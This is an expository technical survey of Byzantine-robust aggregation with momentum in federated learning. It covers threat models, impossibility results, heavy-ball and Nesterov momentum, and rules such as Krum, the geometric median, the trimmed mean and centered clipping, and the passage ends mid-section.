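# Byzantine-robust aggregation with momentum in federated learning: convergence and attacks

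## Federated training, Byzantine workers and momentum

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays on the devices that collected it. A central server keeps the model. Many workers, such as phones, hospitals or machines in a data centre, each compute an update from their own data and send only that update to the server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold text and photographs that are useful for training but often too private to upload.

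In federated training, the server relies on numbers sent by workers, and it cannot check whether a worker is faulty or controlled by an attacker. A participant that may send anything is called Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem that Lamport, Shostak and Pease posed in 1982. Byzantine-robust aggregation combines the workers' messages so that a minority of false ones cannot greatly distort the result. Momentum, an older technique that lets past gradients influence the current step, became important here after researchers found attacks that do a little damage in each of many rounds.

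### One round of training

The model is a vector $x$ of $d$ real numbers, its parameters. In round $t$ the server broadcasts the current model $x_t$ to $n$ workers. Worker $i$ draws a small batch of its own data and computes the gradient $g_{i,t}$, a vector of the same length that points in the direction in which the loss (the model's error on that batch) rises fastest. The workers upload their gradients. The server averages them and moves the model a little way in the opposite direction:

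$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{i,t},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. McMahan and colleagues call this loop FederatedSGD, and weight each worker by the amount of data it holds. For them it was a baseline. In their own method, FederatedAveraging, each worker takes several steps before uploading and the server averages the resulting models, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Proofs about Byzantine workers mostly concern the simpler loop, with equal weights and one upload per worker per round.

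Suppose now that four workers train a model with a single parameter, and that three honest ones send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. If the fourth also sends 1.0, the average is 1.0. If it sends −23, the average is −5, and the model moves five times as far in the wrong direction. To produce any average $U$ it need only send $4U - 3$. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Whenever the server adds up the vectors with fixed non-zero weights $w_i$, a single worker $n$ that sends

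$$\frac{1}{w_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i\, g_{i,t}\Big)$$

makes the result equal to $U$, in any number of dimensions. Changing the weights is no help unless the server already knows which worker deserves a weight of zero.

The median of the same four numbers is 0.9, however far below zero the false one lies. Vectors with millions of coordinates have no single obvious median, and rules such as Krum and the geometric median address this problem in different ways. If the server uses aggregation rule $A$, the robust version of the loop is $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, A(g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t})$.

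### The threat model

Of the $n$ workers, $f$ are Byzantine, a fraction $\delta = f/n$. The other $n-f$ are honest and follow the protocol, and the server does not know which are which. The attackers are usually assumed to know a great deal. Blanchard and colleagues assume that they know the aggregation rule, see the honest workers' vectors and can coordinate their own. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) also assumes omniscient attackers. Few real attackers would see this much, but a guarantee proved under these assumptions holds however much the attackers know.

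The server is assumed to be trustworthy. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023) specifies that Byzantine workers cannot corrupt other workers, falsify their messages or block them on the way to the server. The set of Byzantine workers is also assumed to stay the same throughout training, and any defence that uses workers' past messages depends on this. If the attackers could take over different workers in every round, a worker's record would carry no information about its next message, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no algorithm could then converge. They suggest that the operator register all participants in advance, so that nobody can pose as someone else or as several people.

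In a milder model, data poisoning, the bad workers can corrupt their training data before the run starts but must then follow the protocol. This restricts what they can send, because their gradients must be real gradients of some loss.

The remaining condition is that $f < n/2$. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021), in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, prove that no deterministic algorithm works without it. Take two workers, one of them Byzantine, and suppose that some deterministic algorithm always ends within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the model that is best for the honest one. Worker 1 has a loss whose minimum is at $x_1$. Worker 2 sends the messages of an honest worker whose loss has the same shape but a minimum more than $2\varepsilon$ away from $x_1$. The server receives the same messages whichever worker is Byzantine, so it must give the same output in both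 cases. That output would have to lie within $\varepsilon$ of both minima, which is impossible because they are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The argument holds for every $\varepsilon$, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee even very poor accuracy.

Even a randomized algorithm cannot reliably approximate the honest answer when half of the participants may be Byzantine. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) gives a version of the argument in which half of the participants report data that favour the answer −1, half report data that favour +1, and either half may be the honest one. If an algorithm came within 1/2 of the honest answer with probability at least 2/3 in each case, then with probability at least 1/3 it would output a number within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible.

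### Assumptions about the loss, and the aim

Let $F_i(x)$ be the expected loss of model $x$ on worker $i$'s data, and let $F$ be the average of the $F_i$ over only the set $\mathcal{H}$ of honest workers. The goal is to make $F$ small. The convergence results hold under a few standard conditions.

The first assumption is that $F$ is $L$-smooth, meaning that $\|\nabla F(x) - \nabla F(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. The gradient therefore cannot change abruptly, so a short enough step along it has a predictable effect on $F$. $F$ also has a finite lower bound, $F^*$.

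The honest gradients are unbiased and have bounded variance, meaning $\mathbb{E}[g_{i,t}] = \nabla F_i(x_t)$ and $\mathbb{E}\|g_{i,t} - \nabla F_i(x_t)\|^2 \le \sigma^2$. The noise comes from sampling a small batch, and making the batch $b$ times larger divides the variance by $b$.

Heterogeneity, finally, measures how far the honest workers' true gradients differ because their data differ. At every model $x$, the squared distance between a worker's gradient $\nabla F_i(x)$ and the overall gradient $\nabla F(x)$, averaged over the honest workers, is at most $\zeta^2$.

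Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all workers draw data from the same distribution, so $\zeta^2 = 0$, whereas McMahan and colleagues regarded differing data as a defining feature of the federated setting. Larger batches reduce the sampling variance $\sigma^2$ but not the variation between workers $\zeta^2$. A large $\zeta^2$ also makes an honest worker with unusual data hard to distinguish from an attacker, which can reduce the number of attackers an algorithm can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) allows the disagreement among honest workers to grow with the gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla F(x)\|^2$, and proves that no algorithm can then guarantee any accuracy once the fraction of attackers $\delta$ reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, which is one third when $B=1$.

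Smoothness by itself gives the quantity that nearly all the theorems bound. Without noise or attackers, and with $\eta \le 1/L$, each step lowers $F$ by at least $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2$. The total fall over $T$ rounds cannot exceed $F(x_0) - F^*$, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(x_0)-F^*)}{\eta\,T}.$$

Without gradient noise, the average squared gradient norm goes to zero as training continues. Noise adds a term of order $L\eta\sigma^2$ that does not shrink with $T$, the simplest example of an error floor. Imaizumi and Iiduka (2025), in *Both Asymptotic and Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Quasi-Hyperbolic Momentum using Increasing Batch Size*, obtain such a floor in training without attackers. With a constant step size and batches of $b$ examples, their bound is of order $1/T + \sigma^2/b$, and it drops to $1/T$ if the batch keeps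 growing. Byzantine workers add another floor, which depends on $\delta$, and much of the theory is about how low an algorithm can bring it.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, with many valleys and ridges, and finding the lowest point of such a loss may be NP-hard. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) give this as their reason for targeting stationary points instead, which are models at which the gradient is zero.

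A stationary point is a modest target because it may be a poor local minimum, or a saddle point from which the loss still falls in some directions. The bound covers an average over rounds, so the algorithm of Farhadkhani and colleagues outputs the model from a randomly chosen round. There is no separate guarantee for the last model. The size of the gradient also depends on how the loss is scaled. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya point out that multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies its gradient too but leaves the best model unchanged.

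A small gradient on the training loss does not show how well the model will do on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studied this for convex losses by analyzing how much a trained model's loss changes when one honest training example changes. If $f$ of the $n$ workers are bad, poisoned data worsen that sensitivity by order $f/(n-f)$. Byzantine workers, when they make up at least a third of the total, can worsen it by order $\sqrt{f/(n-2f)}$, even against an aggregation rule that is optimal for the training loss. With 40 bad workers out of 100, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.41, before constants, and the second grows without limit as $f$ approaches $n/2$. Earlier work had found the two kinds of attacker about equally harmful to the training loss.

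### Momentum and its two scalings

Plain gradient descent forgets each gradient as soon as it has used it. Heavy-ball momentum, which Polyak introduced in 1964, keeps a running sum of past gradients whose weights fall off geometrically, and steps along the sum. Papers write it in two ways. For a single stream of gradients $g_t$, with $m_0 = z_0 = 0$ and a momentum factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, they are

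$$\text{damped:}\quad m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, m_t;$$

$$\text{undamped:}\quad z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta'\, z_t.$$

Unrolling the undamped recursion gives $z_t = g_t + \beta g_{t-1} + \beta^2 g_{t-2} + \cdots$, and unrolling the damped one gives exactly $(1-\beta)$ times the same sum. The two therefore produce identical models in every round if

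$$\eta = \frac{\eta'}{1-\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, a step size of 0.01 with undamped momentum is equivalent to a step size of 0.1 with damped momentum. If every gradient were equal to 1, the damped momentum $m_t$ would approach 1 and the undamped momentum $z_t$ would approach 10.

The algebra is simple, but its effect on step size is easy to overlook in practice. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, sets its damping parameter to zero by default, so an experimenter who turns on momentum without changing the learning rate also lengthens the effective step. Yuan, Ying and Sayed (2016), in *On the Influence of Momentum Acceleration on Online Learning*, showed that this can explain much of momentum's apparent benefit. For strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), small constant steps and $\beta$ not too near 1, undamped momentum with step size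 $\eta'$ stays close in every round to plain stochastic gradient descent with step size $\eta'/(1-\beta)$. They saw the same in simulations with neural networks. Comparing $\beta = 0$ with $\beta = 0.9$ at the same undamped step size is therefore largely a comparison of two step sizes. Bounds must also be converted to a common step size before they are compared, as Liu, Gao and Yin (2020) did in *An Improved Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* for an earlier result that used a step size of $\eta/(1-\beta)$.

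Nesterov's momentum, from 1983, first takes a gradient step and then extrapolates along the line between the last two points it reached: $y_t = x_t - \eta' g_t$, then $x_{t+1} = y_t + \beta\,(y_t - y_{t-1})$. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, rewrite this with the same running sum as before:

$$z_t = \beta z_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta'\,(g_t + \beta z_t).$$

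Nesterov momentum counts the newest gradient a second time. At $\beta = 0.9$, heavy-ball gives the latest four gradients the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and Nesterov gives them 1.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. Over a long run both sets of weights add up to $1/(1-\beta)$, so damped and undamped step sizes convert the same way for both methods. In damped form the Nesterov direction is $(1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta m_t$. Imaizumi and Iiduka treat it as one member of the family $(1-\gamma)\,g_t + \gamma m_t$, which gives plain gradient descent at $\gamma = 0$, Nesterov at $\gamma = \beta$ and heavy-ball at $\gamma = 1$.

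Momentum's reputation for speed comes from noise-free problems. On a strongly convex loss whose steepest curvature is 100 times its gentlest, gradient descent removes roughly 1% of the error per step and Nesterov's method roughly 10%. Yuan and colleagues credit heavy-ball with a similar gain, but *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) points out that heavy-ball has no guarantee of beating gradient descent from every starting point. Neither speedup carries over to noisy gradients and non-convex losses. In that setting, Liu, Gao and Yin prove that damped heavy-ball with steps of order $(1-\beta)/L$ or less matches the bound of plain stochastic gradient descent, but they do not prove that it does better.

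Momentum reduces gradient noise. The random part of the momentum $m_t$ has a variance of at most $\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2$, which at $\beta = 0.9$ is 1/19 of the variance of a single gradient. However, $m_t$ lags behind the current gradient because it also averages in gradients computed on earlier models.

### Before or after aggregation

A federated system can keep the running average in either of two places. With worker momentum, each honest worker averages its own gradients and uploads the result:

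$$m_{i,t} = \beta m_{i,t-1} + (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, A(m_{1,t},\dots,m_{n,t}).$$

With server momentum, the workers upload plain gradients and the server averages its own past aggregates:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,A(g_{1,t},\dots,g_{n,t}), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\, m_t.$$

If the aggregation rule $A$ is the ordinary average and every worker takes part in every round, server momentum and worker momentum are the same algorithm, because averaging over workers and averaging over time can be done in either order. Robust rules are not linear, so the order can change the result. Suppose three workers send 0, 0 and 3 in one round and 3, 0 and 0 in the next, and the server uses the median. The median is 0 in both rounds, so averaging the medians gives 0. Averaging each worker's two numbers first gives 1.5, 0 and 1.5, whose median is 1.5. The mean of all six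 numbers is 1.

Unlike server momentum, worker momentum changes the vectors that enter the aggregation rule. It draws the honest vectors closer together, which makes it harder to pass off a false vector as ordinary noise. Farhadkhani and colleagues credit El Mhamdi and co-workers with the first paper on using worker momentum against Byzantine workers, which relied on experiments. Karimireddy and colleagues independently proved convergence. The method requires each worker to store a vector between rounds and be available to update it.

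Server momentum acts on the aggregation rule's output, after any false vector has already affected it, so the rule receives gradients with the same spread as it would without momentum. Xu and colleagues put momentum on the server to save communication rounds, and because phones or sensors that take part only occasionally then don't need to store anything. They rely on the aggregation rule for defence within each round.

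## Aggregation rules and how their robustness is measured

In one round, the server receives vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, which are gradients or, under worker momentum, running averages of gradients. An aggregation rule has to estimate the average of the honest vectors without knowing which ones are honest. Suppose five workers train a model with two parameters, and the four honest ones send (2, 2), (1, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 1). Their average is (2.25, 1.75). The fifth worker is Byzantine and sends (2, 50), which moves the plain average of all five to (2.2, 11.4).

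### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat the simple rule of outputting whichever received vector has the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One attacker sends a vector so remote that the average of all the vectors moves far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average. The server picks the second attacker's vector because the average of a set of vectors minimises the total squared distance to them.

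Krum, the rule they propose instead, ignores remote vectors. For each $v_i$ the server computes the squared distances to the other vectors, keeps the $n-f-2$ smallest and adds them up:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|v_i - v_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. The output is the vector with the lowest score. In the example each vector has $5-1-2 = 2$ neighbours. The vector (2, 2) lies at squared distance 1 from both (1, 2) and (2, 1), so it scores 2. Those two score 3 each, (4, 2) scores 4 + 5 = 9, and (2, 50) scores 2304 + 2305 = 4609. Krum outputs (2, 2).

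An attacker that wants Krum to choose its vector must send one close to the honest vectors. Suppose the fifth worker sends (1.5, 1.5) instead. This vector is at squared distance 0.5 from three honest vectors and has a score of 1, lower than the best honest score of 1.5. Krum therefore outputs the attacker's vector, which is 0.79 away from the honest average.

Scoring each vector on its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours limits how far away such a winner can be. An honest vector's score leaves out $f+1$ of the other vectors, at least one of which must be honest. The neighbours it counts, including any false ones, are at least as close to it as that omitted honest vector. Every term in an honest score is therefore no larger than some squared distance between two honest vectors, and a false vector can win only if its score is at least as low as every honest score. The proof also relies on the winner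 having honest neighbours, which $n \ge 2f+3$ guarantees. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse a variant, Krum\*, which counts one more neighbour and tolerates any $f < n/2$.

Krum compares every pair of vectors, which takes time of order $n^2(d + \log n)$, and keeps only one vector. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ vectors with the lowest scores, so $m=1$ gives Krum and $m=n$ gives the plain average. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) sets $m = n-f-2$, while *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz et al., 2026) obtains its strongest guarantee at $m = n-f$. The latter also reports that practitioners mostly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum, and that Multi-Krum is faster and more robust in published comparisons.

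### The geometric median and RFA

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors, with the distances left unsquared:

$$\mathrm{GM}(v_1,\dots,v_n) \in \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^n \|z - v_i\|.$$

Leaving out the square greatly reduces the influence of outliers. When $z$ moves slightly, the rate at which its distance to $v_i$ changes depends on the direction of $v_i$, not on how far away it is, so a vector 48 units away has no more influence than one 1 unit away. In the example, the other four vectors lie to the left of, to the right of, below and above (2, 2). Their directions cancel, so (2, 2) is the geometric median, and it would still be the median if the attacker sent (2, 5000). If the attacker instead sends the nearby vector (1.5, 1.5), the geometric median moves to about (1.79, 1.65).

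There is no general formula for this point. RFA (robust federated averaging), due to Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, approximates it by repeated weighted averages:

$$z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\max(\nu, \|z - v_i\|)}.$$

The small constant $\nu$ smooths the problem and prevents division by zero when $z$ equals a received vector. Starting from the plain average (2.2, 11.4), the second coordinate falls to 4.62, 2.58 and 2.11 in three passes. Karimireddy and colleagues also use three passes in their experiments, as RFA's inventors advise. Each pass takes on the order of $nd$ operations.

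*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) contains a short proof that the geometric median is robust. Let $z$ be the median, $S$ the set of $n-f$ honest vectors, $\bar v_S$ their average, and $D = \|z - \bar v_S\|$ the error. By the triangle inequality, an honest $v_i$ is at least $D - \|v_i - \bar v_S\|$ away from $z$, and a false one is at least $\|v_i - \bar v_S\| - D$ away. The total distance from $z$ is no larger than the total distance from $\bar v_S$, because $z$ minimises it. Adding up the inequalities, the terms for the false vectors cancel, which leaves

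$$(n-2f)\, D \le 2\sum_{i \in S}\|v_i - \bar v_S\|, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{2(n-f)}{n-2f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|v_i - \bar v_S\|.$$

With 5 Byzantine workers out of 25, the error is at most 8/3 times the average distance between an honest vector and the honest average, whatever vectors the attackers send.

### Coordinate-wise rules, minimum-diameter averaging and Bulyan

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the $n$ values of each coordinate, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the remaining $n-2f$:

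$$[\mathrm{TM}(v_1,\dots,v_n)]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} v_{(j),k},$$

where $v_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest value of coordinate $k$. Both rules are cheap, and both tolerate any $f < n/2$.

Minimum-diameter averaging checks every subset of $n-f$ vectors and averages the one whose two most distant members are closest together. It too works for any $f < n/2$, but the number of subsets grows exponentially. There are 53,130 subsets with 5 attackers among 25 workers, and more than $10^{20}$ with 20 among 100.

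Bulyan, which El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced in 2018, addresses a weakness of rules that compare vectors only by distance. Honest vectors with millions of coordinates are far apart because small differences add up, so an attacker can put a very large error into one coordinate without its vector being unusually far from the others. Bulyan first runs Krum (or a similar rule) repeatedly, removing the selected vector from the pool each time, until it has chosen $n-2f$ vectors. In each coordinate it then averages the $n-4f$ chosen values closest to their median. Bulyan requires $n \ge 4f+3$, which allows only about half as many attackers as the other rules.

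The following table gives each rule's error on the five-worker example (the distance from its output to the honest average), the computation it requires, and its tolerance for Byzantine workers.

| Rule | Error, attacker at (2, 50) | Error, attacker at (1.5, 1.5) | Order of server's work | Largest $f$ when $n=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9.65 | 0.16 | $nd$ | 0 |
| Krum | 0.35 | 0.79 | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | 11 |
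| Geometric median | 0.35 | 0.47 | $nd$ per pass | 12 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.35 | 0.35 | $nd$ | 12 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.35 | 0.42 | $nd\log n$ | 12 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0 | 0.64 | exponential in $n$ | 12 |
| Bulyan | needs 7 workers | needs 7 workers | $n^2 d$ | 5 |

The plain average does best against the nearby attacker. Minimum-diameter averaging is perfect against the remote attacker but second worst against the nearby one, where it discards the honest outlier (4, 2) and keeps the false vector. One example is not enough to rank the rules, so theorists look for bounds that hold for every possible set of vectors.

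### Why every rule has some error

Suppose 25 workers, up to 5 of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter. Twenty workers send 0 and five send 1. If the five that sent 1 are Byzantine, all the honest workers sent 0, so the honest average is 0. If five of those that sent 0 are Byzantine, the honest average is 5/20 = 0.25. The server receives the same numbers in both cases. If it outputs 0, it is off by 0.25 in the second case, and if it outputs anything else, it is wrong in the first.

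Farhadkhani and colleagues use this construction to prove that, for every deterministic rule, the error can reach $f/(n-f)$ times the greatest distance between two honest vectors. Karimireddy and colleagues state a version for random vectors. If the expected squared distance between two honest vectors is $\rho^2$, there are cases in which every rule has an expected squared error of order $\delta\rho^2$. Adding workers does not lower this bound if the fraction of attackers stays the same, but reducing $\rho$ through larger batches or worker momentum does.

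### Definitions of robustness

Blanchard and colleagues gave the first formal definition in terms of the direction of the output. The expected output must make an acute angle with the true gradient, and its second, third and fourth moments must not be much larger than those of an honest gradient. Krum meets this condition only while the gradient is large compared with its noise. Their theorem requires $\|\nabla F\| > C\sigma$ with

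$$C = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)},$$

which is about 11.3 for $n=25$ and $f=5$. If the noise of a single example is as large as the gradient itself, each worker would need a batch of 127 examples. As training approaches a stationary point the gradient shrinks towards zero, and no fixed batch size is enough.

Three later definitions compare the output $\hat v = A(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ with the average of the honest vectors rather than with the true gradient. They differ in how they measure the honest vectors' spread.

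Karimireddy and colleagues treat the honest vectors as random and independent, with $\mathbb{E}\|v_i - v_j\|^2 \le \rho^2$ for every honest pair. A rule is a $(\delta_{\max}, c)$-robust aggregator if, for every $\delta \le \delta_{\max}$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat v - \bar v_S\|^2 \le c\,\delta\rho^2.$$

Here $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest fraction of attackers the rule can withstand, and $c$ measures its accuracy. The definition is demanding because the factor $\delta$ on the right requires the rule to return the exact average when there are no attackers.

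The $(f,\lambda)$-resilient averaging of Farhadkhani and colleagues involves no probability. For every set of $n$ vectors and every subset $S$ of size $n-f$,

$$\|\hat v - \bar v_S\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\|v_i - v_j\|.$$

The condition must hold for every $S$ because any $n-f$ of the vectors might be the honest ones. If the honest vectors are identical, the right-hand side is zero, so the rule must return their common value. Comparative gradient elimination, which averages the $n-f$ shortest vectors, fails this requirement because attackers can send vectors shorter than the common one, and the server then includes them in the average.

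Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replace the greatest distance with the variance. A rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, again for every set of vectors and every $S$ of size $n-f$,

$$\|\hat v - \bar v_S\|^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|v_i - \bar v_S\|^2.$$

One unusual honest worker can make the greatest distance large, but it affects the variance less when there are many workers. The error floor in their convergence theorem is proportional to $\kappa$. Later work has adopted the definition. For instance, *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) states its guarantees in terms of $\kappa$.

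These three definitions are connected by the fact that the variance of a set of vectors is half the average squared distance between pairs of them, counting each vector's zero distance to itself. The variance is therefore at most half the greatest squared distance, so a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ satisfies the $(f,\lambda)$ definition with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$. By the same identity, its expected squared error is at most $\kappa\rho^2/2$, which meets the $(\delta_{\max}, c)$ definition with $c = \kappa/(2\delta)$. For $c$ to be a constant, $\kappa$ must shrink in proportion to $\delta$, and for some rules it does not. Conversely, the greatest squared distance is at most $2(n-f)$ times the variance, so a finite $\lambda$ implies $\kappa \le 2(n-f)\lambda^2$, a bound that worsens as workers are added.

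A more recent definition, soft $\gamma$-Byzantine resilience, returns to the angle. Xu and colleagues require that

$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\hat v], \nabla F\rangle \ge (1-\sin\gamma)\|\nabla F\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\|\hat v\|^2 \le c_1\|\nabla F\|^2 + c_2,$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 90 degrees. The first condition guarantees that the server's step points downhill on average, and the second limits its length. Compared with the definition of Blanchard and colleagues, it drops the third and fourth moments. It describes a rule together with a particular attack, data set and model, so nobody can check it from the rule's formula alone.

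Xu and colleagues derive it from $\kappa$. A rule with coefficient $\kappa$ satisfies the second condition with $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 2\sigma^2/(n-f) + 2\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)$. It satisfies the first wherever the gradient norm stays above some threshold larger than $\sqrt{\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}$. For Krum\* with 5 attackers out of 25 and identically distributed data, that threshold is about $2.8\sigma$, much less than the $11.3\sigma$ that the original theorem requires of Krum, but it is still not zero. Closer to a stationary point the angle condition can fail, and they substitute a weaker inequality that holds everywhere:

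$$\langle \mathbb{E}[\hat v], \nabla F\rangle \ge \tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2 - \tfrac12\kappa(\sigma^2+\zeta^2).$$

The subtracted term becomes part of the error floor.

### The coefficients compared

The $\lambda$ that Farhadkhani and colleagues prove for the coordinate-wise rules contains the factor $\Delta = \min\{2\sqrt{n-f}, \sqrt d\}$. The table assumes $n=25$, $f=5$ and a model with at least 80 parameters, so there are 20 honest workers and $\Delta$ is 8.94. Smaller coefficients are better. The values of $\kappa$ are proved upper bounds. Those for Krum\* and Multi-Krum\* come from Bareilles and colleagues, and those for the geometric median and the trimmed mean come from Allouah and colleagues.

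| Rule | Formula for $\lambda$ | $\lambda$ | Bound on $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any rule | $\frac{f}{n-f}$ | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | $\frac{2f}{n-f}$ | 0.50 | – |
| Multi-Krum\*, averaging $n-f$ vectors | $\frac{f}{n-f}\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\Big)$ | 0.54 | 4.43 |
| Geometric median | $1+\frac{n-f}{\sqrt{n(n-2f)}}$ | 2.03 | 7.11 |
| Krum\* | $1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}$ | 2.15 | 7.77 |
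| Trimmed mean | $\frac{f}{n-f}\Delta$ | 2.24 | 2.67 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $\frac{n}{2(n-f)}\Delta$ | 5.59 | – |

Minimum-diameter averaging is the best rule by the first measure, within a factor of two of the optimum. Multi-Krum\* is nearly as good, and the server can compute it in polynomial time.

The trimmed mean looks mediocre under $\lambda$ and good under $\kappa$. Its $\lambda$ is loose because Farhadkhani and colleagues bound the greatest distance in each coordinate separately, which introduces $\Delta$ into the bound. Variances add exactly across coordinates, so the proof by Allouah and colleagues gives a bound that does not depend on the dimension, $\kappa = 6f(n-f)/(n-2f)^2$. Converting this to $\lambda$ with $\lambda = \sqrt{\kappa/2}$ gives 1.15 instead of 2.24. The advantage of the trimmed mean disappears as attackers approach half of the workers. When they make up 40%,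 the upper bounds on $\kappa$ are 36 for the trimmed mean and the geometric median, and 18 for Krum\*, against a lower bound of 2.

These are upper bounds, so the true coefficients may be smaller. Bareilles and colleagues define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which a rule satisfies the definition, and try to bound it from above and below. The constant 6 in Allouah and colleagues' bound for Krum\* can be reduced to $(1+\sqrt2)^2 \approx 5.83$, although they had called their analysis tight. For a lower bound, suppose that 12 of 25 workers send 1 and 13 send 0. Krum\* scores each vector by its distances to its 20 nearest vectors, itself included. The zeros have a slightly lower score because there is one more of them, so Krum\* outputs 0. If the five Byzantine workers are all among the zeros, the honest average is 0.6 and the honest variance is 0.24, which gives $\kappa^* \ge 0.36/0.24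 = 1.5$. Krum\*'s true coefficient therefore lies between 1.5 and 7.77. For Multi-Krum\* the range is 1.33 to 4.43. The ranges overlap, so it is not yet proven that Multi-Krum\* has the better worst case here.

Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, but Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved the finite $\lambda$ in the table for the same rule, and a finite $\lambda$ implies a finite $\kappa$. Converting $\lambda$ to $\kappa$ in this example gives 11.6. The bound from Bareilles and colleagues is lower, and for a given fraction of attackers it does not grow with the number of workers.

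### Failure without any attackers

When $f=0$, the trimmed mean trims nothing and becomes the plain average, with $\kappa = 0$, whereas the bound for Krum\* only falls to 5.83 and that for the geometric median to 4. The nonzero bounds reflect a limitation of the rules themselves. Karimireddy and colleagues give three examples in which such rules fail even though every worker is honest and all draw their data from the same distribution.

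In the first example, an odd number of workers each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but Krum, Bulyan and the median can only output +1 or −1. As the number of workers grows, the plain average approaches 0, while the error of the other three rules stays at exactly 1.

Noise with a single peak can also pull the median away from the mean if it is skewed. For example, the density $p(x) = 3x^{-4}$ for $x \ge 1$ has mean 1.5, variance 0.75 and median $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. As the number of workers grows, the median of their values converges to 1.26 because it gives no extra weight to the rare large values that raise the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues cite evidence that heavy-tailed gradients are common in deep learning, particularly on language tasks and imbalanced data.

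The third example is an experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It used a version in which each digit class was half as common as the one before, so the two most common classes held about 75% of the images. The data was divided at random among 16 workers, each of which computed gradients from one image at a time. Gradients from images of the same digit resemble each other, so most of the vectors in a round formed one or two clusters. Krum, the coordinate-wise median and RFA followed those clusters and ignored the rest. Their accuracy stopped at about 75%, which is what a model gets by learning only the two most common digits. The trimmed mean, which still averages many of the values, was not limited to this accuracy.

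They also prove that for some simple convex problems with bounded noise, plain averaging converges to the optimum while Krum, RFA and the coordinate-wise median do not, however many honest workers take part. How much this matters in practice depends on the noise. Large batches make the noise nearly Gaussian, hence symmetric and single-peaked, so they consider these rules adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing are general repairs that average some of the vectors together before applying the rule.

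### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues designed centered clipping to return nearly the exact average when there are few attackers. The server starts from a guess $u$, by default the previous round's aggregate, and shortens any vector that lies more than a radius $\tau$ away from it:

$$u \leftarrow u + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v_i - u)\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|v_i - u\|}\Big).$$

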